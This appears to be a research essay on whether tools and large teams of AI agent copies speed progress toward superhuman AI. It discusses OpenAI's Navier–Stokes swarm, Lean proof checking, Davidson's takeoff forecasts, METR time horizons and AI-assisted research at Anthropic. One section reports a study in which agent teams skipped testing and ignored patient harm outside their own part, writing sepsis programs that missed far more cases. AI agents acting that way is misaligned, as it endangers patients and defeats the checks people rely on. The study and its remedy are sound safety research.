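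Checks from outside the team are more promising, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Similarly, in optimisation problems, a program can score every attempt. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a coordinating agent that directed coding agents matched or beat other automated methods on 13 of 15 such problems. With the same budget of $50 per problem, it beat a rival team of agents on 10 and tied on 2. Because both systems were teams, the result is evidence for good coordination but doesn't show whether a single agent could have done as well for $50.

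### Agents in teams check less

Adding copies of a model adds checking only if some of them check the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in November that agents often check less when they work in a team. They gave a programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another.

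One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss to save money. The researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times.

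Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

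To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. Mythos Preview's teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than its single agents did, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Agents tended to treat problems outside their own part of the job as someone else's. Across the five models, the single agents' lead on this job averaged 24 points. Adjusting for whether the agents had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the lead to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

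Such an adjustment can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, because careful runs may differ from careless ones in other ways. The explanation was also weaker for the news program, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Because missing cases saved money, a low safety score doesn't show that a team was less capable. But a team that rarely runs its own finished program will probably miss ordinary bugs too.

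Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, even when they were told to look for safety failures in the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis job with every model. All the models were Anthropic's, so it is unclear how far the problem or the remedy applies to other companies' models.

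### How large a team can get

Most controlled experiments have used small teams. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine copies of two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven copies, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its copies debated. The number of turns grew faster than the number of copies. By their formula, ten copies would need about 157 turns for a task that one agent finishes in 7, though this extrapolates from teams of four or fewer.

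*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. A different team size might produce the best application, because token use per agent doesn't measure quality.

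These limits come mostly from communication overhead. Copies that attempt a problem separately and send their answers to an automatic checker avoid this overhead, so there is no obvious point at which adding more copies stops helping, as long as their attempts differ enough. No controlled experiment has compared teams of anywhere near 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI ran on one mathematical problem in 2026.

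## OpenAI's 10,000 agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had solved a problem that had been open for about ninety years. The run is the largest public example of tools and self-delegation being used together.

### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. In suitable units they are

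∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, Δ*u* is the effect of viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The answer wasn't obvious, because viscosity tends to smooth out motion. Real fluids are made of molecules and never move infinitely fast, so a blowup is a failure of the equations and has no immediate practical consequences.

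In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that some smooth flow under a smooth outside force breaks down. (A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats in every direction.)

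OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite. An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the hard part was keeping the force smooth. The agents found a flow in which the other terms of the equation become enormous but almost cancel, so the force only has to make up the small difference.

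The proof settled the prize problem as the institute had posed it, but it covered only fluids acted on by an outside force. Nobody had yet shown whether a fluid can blow up without one.

### Eighty-eight hours

The fullest account of the run is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the unfinished model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to other agents in their group. OpenAI gave groups different versions of each problem, so for Navier–Stokes some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they blow up.

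The agents first succeeded on one of the easier problems. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received such prompts.

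The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. Since the Euler proof took about 50 hours, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes can't have lasted much more than 38. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verifying it.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that, though OpenAI's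 own costs may be quite different.

The dates support the premise that a developer who can train a model can also run many copies of it at once. OpenAI had thousands of copies working about a week after this round of training began, before it had ended.

### What Lean contributes

Lean users write a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. It rejects a proof with even one wrong sign or missing case. Anyone can repeat the check, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the mathematics is correct.

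People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof of blowup under a rough force, but such a proof wouldn't settle the prize problem.

OpenAI had already found that proofs are hard to judge without a checker such as Lean. In February 2026 it published its model's attempts at ten research problems. According to *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI at first thought the attempt at the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Lean almost never accepts a false proof of the statement it is given, so a developer can run many attempts without being misled by wrong answers.

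For the Navier–Stokes run, however, OpenAI describes the translation into Lean as a separate stage that began after the agents had their proof. The agents could run code and may have formally checked some pieces along the way, but by OpenAI's account Codex, not a proof checker, chose the ideas that passed between groups. The run was therefore quite different from making 10,000 independent attempts and using Lean to identify the one that worked.

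Lean can also establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes an "enormous" proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof in November with one of the company's internal models. It existed only in Lean, and mathematicians began extracting its strategy from the code.

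### Whose method it was

The agents built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent several years on an unusual approach that relies on the outside force. They build an infinite sequence of smooth flows, each with a smooth force, and add them together. The combined flow blows up, but the combined force is no longer smooth. By 2023 they had a blowup of this kind for a version of the Euler equations. The remaining step was to keep the force smooth.

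Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, did this for the Euler equations in August 2026 with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. They announced it about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and a rumour about their work had prompted OpenAI's run. In a related paper, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), they and a co-author explain that they supplied the ideas for adapting the method and left "delicate bookkeeping" to the models.

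Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. The coincidence looked suspicious to him because few other people were pursuing the forced approach, but he said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and wasn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It also recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

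The dispute affects how much the agents had left to discover. Even on OpenAI's account, people had recently found a promising approach to the problem, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But the agents seem to have contributed ideas of their own. Mathematicians at Fudan University reuse two of them in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026).

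### How much came from the copies

There is no known published run of the same model on the same problem with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the copies, the tools, the hints from people or the model itself, which OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

Running many copies saved time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Much of that text was probably duplicated work or dead ends, so one agent might have needed far fewer tokens, but it could hardly have finished in four days.

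It is harder to say whether the copies solved something that a single agent never would have. The Euler proof was itself a major result and took only about 100 agents. OpenAI also used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but its September announcement included no solution to any other Millennium problem. This suggests that a large number of copies isn't enough by itself, although it wasn't a full test because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems partway through.

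OpenAI provided a much better comparison a month later, on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Almost every manuscript came from one agent and one prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that calls this a "striking difference" from the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than look for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

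*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each of the October results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes run used 13 million tokens, so it did about as much work as a single agent did for one of the October results. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI may therefore have paid less for 372 results from agents working alone than for one result from agents working together. In August, an early version of GPT-6 Astra had made advances on ten open problems. The tokens for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at public prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

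These were mostly easier problems. The exception concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on one line. The October release includes a proof that none of them lies beyond a certain distance from that line, which nobody had been able to show for any fixed distance. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the three hours the others averaged. Large amounts of computation may therefore matter mainly for problems at the edge of what a model can do. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help most when a single agent usually fails.

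It also means a swarm's advantage may not last long. If the next model can solve the same problem alone, the copies have brought the result forward by one model generation, which is now a matter of months. OpenAI could test this by giving Navier–Stokes to a single agent, but because the proof is now public, the agent would have to run on a model that was not trained on it.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force, and checked the proof in Lean. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the paths that mathematicians had expected to lead to the result. Alpöge and Buckmaster are not known to have used a swarm of 10,000 agents. If they didn't, their expert knowledge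 of which strategy to try may have replaced a great deal of searching. But they also had newer models than OpenAI had in September, and they haven't published the computation figures needed for a fair comparison.

### Fields without a checker

The results of autumn 2026 are good evidence that AI became superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. No mathematician could make progress on 372 problems across most of mathematics in a lifetime, let alone by spending a few hours on each. How much this implies about other work depends largely on the role of checking.

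In the October release, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received. That is a high rate for open problems, but the successes are useful only if someone can identify them. Suppose a model wrote 4,000 plans for reforming a health service, and 9% of them were excellent. If an expert needed a week to judge each plan, finding the excellent ones would take about 80 years of expert work, and experts might well disagree about which ones they were. More copies of the model would make this worse by adding plans faster than anyone could read them.

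Even mathematics has only partly escaped this problem. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the October results, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that mathematicians are left to check the rest. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and repaired more than a dozen others. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is important or contains a new idea.

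Most cognitive work is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a health reform. Tests catch many mistakes in software but miss those nobody thought to test for. A laboratory experiment can show that a drug doesn't work, but it takes months and a lot of money. In AI research, a training run produces a score, but each run uses computing power that the copies also need. In politics or business strategy, the result may take years to appear and still be open to interpretation. Copies should therefore help most where checks are quick, cheap and reliable, and AI will probably become superhuman in those fields first. A gap measured in one of them, such as mathematics, is likely to be shorter than the gap for most cognitive work.

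The Navier–Stokes run itself provides the best argument against this conclusion. If Lean played little part in the search, the agents must have judged for themselves which of their ideas were promising, and they judged well enough to reach a correct proof within days. A model that learns from problems with checkable answers might acquire judgement that also works where there is no checker. Informal mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a careful reader can find the mistake in an argument from the text alone. A plausible plan for a company or a clinical trial can fail because of facts that appear nowhere in the plan. Researchers could test whether the agents' judgement extends to such cases by asking a single agent and a large team to predict the results of new experiments, then running them.

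## Forecasting models and the argument from steady trends

A swarm that finds one proof a model generation early saves a few months on one problem. To estimate how much such savings could shorten the gap to superhuman AI, a forecaster has to model better algorithms, better chips, larger budgets and automated research on the same timescale. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the survey that expressed the value of tools in terms of training compute, built a detailed model of this kind in 2023 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

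### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the tasks.

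AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Roughly half of world output pays for human labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. The 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

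The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten did with 2020 algorithms, software has improved tenfold. The three terms multiply, so if each doubles in a year, effective compute grows eightfold.

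Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of them. The evidence for this number, from biology and earlier AI systems, is weak, and he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how long it would take to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, working in stages and adding more detail at each one.

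| Version of the estimate | Size of the gap | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 10,000-fold | 8 years |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 10,000-fold | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the research and other work | 10,000-fold | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | about 2,000-fold | 3 years |

AI's own contribution cuts the time to cross the gap from twelve years to five, so the forecast depends heavily on automated research. The time in the last row is shorter partly because many of the varied runs assume a smaller gap, and partly because some assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs took less than about ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

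Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, which looks late after the progress of the past three years. An earlier date would also mean less time to cross the gap, for two reasons. The gap can't be larger than the distance from the biggest existing training run to human level, so it is smaller if human level is close. The biggest run would also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so its developer could scale up quickly by buying more.

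The three years cover only the run-up to human-level AI. For the takeoff that follows, Davidson's best guess was less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten. If ten times the effort brought ten times the speed, software efficiency would double ten times in a year, improving about a thousandfold. Diminishing returns would reduce that figure. Davidson gave this stage much less attention than the run-up, where he thought a sudden acceleration was most likely to begin.

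### How many months a tool could save

The model has no separate term for tools, but the compute-equivalent gains in Davidson's later survey are in the right units. On a logarithmic scale, an enhancement worth *g* times the training compute covers this share of a 10,000-fold gap:

log *g* / log 10,000

A fivefold gain covers 17% of the gap, and a 20-fold gain covers 33%. If effective compute grew at a constant rate over the three years, these gains would save six to twelve months.

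This is only an illustration. The three-year median comes from runs in which the typical gap was about 2,000-fold, and on that smaller gap the same gains would save eight to fourteen months. Davidson's best-guess run has a 10,000-fold gap and lasts five years, so they would save ten to twenty months. Growth in the model also speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so a tool saves more time near the start of the crossing than near the end.

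A bigger problem is that the calculation gives the tools to the system at the end of the gap and withholds them from the system at the start. If both have the same tools, the saving disappears, as with any one-time jump. What matters is how the value of tools changes along the way, so the share of the gap saved is

log (*g* at the end / *g* at the start) / log 10,000

Suppose tools give the weaker system a factor of 5 and the stronger one a factor of 20. That fourfold difference covers 15% of the gap, or about five months out of three years. If the factors are reversed, the gap grows by about five months. This could happen, since some 2026 coding tests suggest that stronger models gain less from a scaffold than weaker ones do.

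The same reasoning applies to takeoff itself, where tools save less time the faster progress already is. If automated research makes software double ten times a year, a tool that gives a fivefold gain saves less than three months, and one that gives a twentyfold gain saves about five. Without that help from AI, effective compute in Davidson's simple calculation grows only about threefold a year, and the same tools would save between one and a half and two and a half years. Someone who expects research by copies to make takeoff very short therefore can't also expect tools to shorten it by many months.

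### A shift in level or a change of slope

On a logarithmic graph of steady progress, a one-time jump from a new tool raises the line without changing its slope. The main objection to the argument from tools is that past trends already include many such jumps. Developers have given models step-by-step prompts, browsers, code interpreters and training in reasoning, and each helped produce the slope that forecasters now extrapolate.

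If larger training runs and better algorithms triple effective compute every year, and developers also find one enhancement a year worth a factor of five, the measured trend is fifteenfold a year. A forecaster who extends that trend has already counted next year's enhancement, and adding another factor of five would count it twice. For tools to make the gap shorter than the trend predicts, enhancements would have to get bigger or come more often.

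The objection is strong for tools like those developers have been adding for years, but weaker for methods that weren't in use when the trends were measured. Nobody ran thousands of communicating copies on one problem in 2023 or 2024, so the trends from those years can't include any gains from such teams.

### Tools in METR's time horizons

METR's record of time horizons is a good test of the objection because METR measures agents rather than bare models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first choose a scaffold that suits the model and fix obvious faults that appear on a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each test task six times. METR fits a curve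 relating success to how long each task takes people, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times after an update to the tasks. The last column converts them into growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
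| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row relies on older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not retest these models, partly because its scaffold would have needed significant changes to work with them. Comparisons between agents are therefore safest from GPT-4 onwards. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time, which the earlier set put at 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024.

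Even so, the slope has become steeper in a record that included tools throughout. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, attributes the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, when that kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. On this view, the steeper slope is a large one-time gain spread over two or three years.

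In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an argument that larger reinforcement learning runs might bring the time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. Training models to use tools and reason at length was probably the biggest change in how developers made agents, yet it steepened the trend only moderately, which is good evidence for the objection.

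The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which was only two and a half months older. Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end matched the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement was consistent with anything from almost no progress to a very large jump.

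METR's tasks are now too easy for this purpose. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 35%. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

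METR's trend is a more reliable guide to how fast AI time horizons are growing than to how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human working times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

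METR's update also includes a small experiment on scaffolds. METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and ran five models in both. The largest change was for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, about six-tenths of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at recent rates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changed by only 7%. When METR ran three models on the newer tasks in both systems, the results were nearly the same. METR was trying to reproduce its results, not improve them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a much better scaffold would add.

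METR's time-horizon series supports the trend objection for tools, but it can't settle the question for copies, because METR's definition of a long task leaves out most of what copies can do. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or copies could share them out. In a long task, each step has to depend on the last, as when tracking down a fault that keeps revealing new faults. A team of agents could therefore do vastly more work in a week without any change in the time horizon.

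The trend also does not carry over directly to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take fifteen months at the fastest rate in METR's record. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, so the lag may be getting longer. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and better tools for finding relevant files and past decisions might close part of the difference.

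### Learning from human writing

A trend can also flatten. In 2023 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that language models get their abilities by imitating what people have written, so their progress should slow when their output is about as good as the best human work. A program that learns chess by playing against itself doesn't rely on human examples, so it wouldn't slow down for this reason. If the argument is right, rapid progress up to human level is weak evidence of how fast language models will improve beyond it.

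Cotton-Barratt saw several ways for language models to improve. Developers can train a model directly on tasks where success is easy to measure. They can also use a scaffold to give the model more time to think, then train the next model to produce those more considered answers immediately. If that model also improves when it has time to think, they can repeat the process. He expected this to be gradual, though large amounts of computing power could speed it up. He was unsure whether models could keep improving their own scaffolds, because nobody knew how quickly the returns would fall.

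A plateau near human level would lengthen the gap, but it would also make tools and copies more important. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a tool that adds a modest improvement saves a long wait for a model that performs as well without it. The tool's compute-equivalent gain would also be very large, because even a small increase in score takes an enormous amount of training compute on a nearly flat scaling curve.

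The mathematical results of 2026 show that imitation does not limit how capable a model can become where a computer or a careful reader can check the answer. In other fields, it may still be a limit. To keep improving, a model needs training material that is better than what people have written, and in medicine or engineering, finding out which of its ideas are better may take slow experiments.

### Fast progress without a break

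The writer Scott Alexander took some comfort from steady trends, reasoning that if each model is better than the last by a predictable amount, years should pass between AI that matches human geniuses and AI that could overpower humanity. In a reply on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and did not expect that to change. He still thought AI could go from expert level to vastly superhuman in under a year.

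Like Karnofsky, he pointed to how many copies the training computers could run. GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations to train, or about 3 × 10^18 a second over four months. Producing one token takes about 10^12 operations, so the same computers could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. Davidson assumed that each later generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training then takes a hundred times as much computing power but running takes only ten times as much, so each generation can work on ten times as many tasks at once. Two generations after GPT-4, that would be about 30 million tasks.

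If that model were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow about 100,000-fold, from hundreds to tens of millions. The steady trends of the past came from a research workforce that grew fairly slowly. A much larger workforce might make the same series of small improvements in far less time, without needing a sudden leap in ability.

This reply answers the objection from steady trends for copies that do research, but not for tools in general. It works only if adding workers speeds up research, which depends on what research needs besides workers.

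### Whether compute limits what copies can do

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into research to what comes out. A simple version for AI has two inputs. *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments, each measured relative to its present level. With equal weights, they combine into a total research input

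*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and the speed of progress is proportional to *R*^λ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like a kitchen that needs one oven for each cook. When σ is above 1, enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The number λ accounts for duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when λ is below 1, doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress, because people or copies working in parallel repeat some of one another's work.

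The table shows what the formula gives for Davidson's 100,000-fold increase in labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Speed of progress, no duplication (λ = 1) | Speed of progress, heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 316 times | 18 times |
| 1.5 | about 13,000 times | 115 times |

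The equal weights are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When σ is below 1, the speedup has a limit that no number of copies can exceed. A fairly small change in σ can turn a modest speedup into an explosive one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, which would let AI research accelerate without many more chips. When they accounted for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was about zero.

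The second version rests on a plausible worry that useful experiments must grow along with the best models. If a new training method has to be tested on a model at least a tenth as large as the best existing one, each test needs more compute as the best models grow, and a fixed stock of chips allows fewer tests. Millions of extra researchers could choose the tests more carefully, but they couldn't run more of them. This limit mostly goes away if small experiments reliably predict results on large models. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute and wages, and they proposed randomised trials to get a better estimate. Until someone runs those trials, the evidence doesn't strongly favour either version.

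*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible limits besides experiments, including shortages of data, of computing power to train the next model and of computing power to run the AI researchers. The copies in Davidson's calculation use all the machines that trained the model, so a company running every copy would need other chips for experiments. Human labour can also be a limit if AI can do only some parts of the research.

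*Efficiency vs Capability* concentrates on that last limit and leaves out experiments. In its model, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The first effect is like having more copies, and it brings less and less benefit while people remain essential to some tasks. A tool that lets AI take over one of those tasks contributes to the second effect and could make the existing copies much more useful.

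Direct evidence from inside the companies is hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that bears most directly on σ.

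Davidson's estimate of less than a year can still hold if the bottleneck is moderate. It requires research to go about ten times faster, which the formula allows at σ = 0.8 if copies duplicate little of one another's work, or at σ = 1 if they duplicate a lot. The estimate fails if σ is 0.5 or below and the stock of chips is fixed. In that case, the most valuable tools would be those that reduce the computing power experiments need. At σ = 0.5, multiplying the workforce by 100,000 only doubles the research input, and halving the computing power needed for every experiment would then double it again.

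## AI-assisted research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

If copies of a model speed up the research that produces the next one, each equal improvement should take less time than the last. Two companies released evidence on this in autumn 2026. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its code too.

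### How Anthropic uses its agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote all of the company's code in its first years. In 2023 they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 agents could edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

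In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

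Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had never thought it worth four years of anyone's time, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

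Anthropic also had a group of agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. On the scale it used, 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, reached 97% after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, at about $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, this is a clear case of copies doing AI research cheaply.

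The agents are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, a model five months older. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

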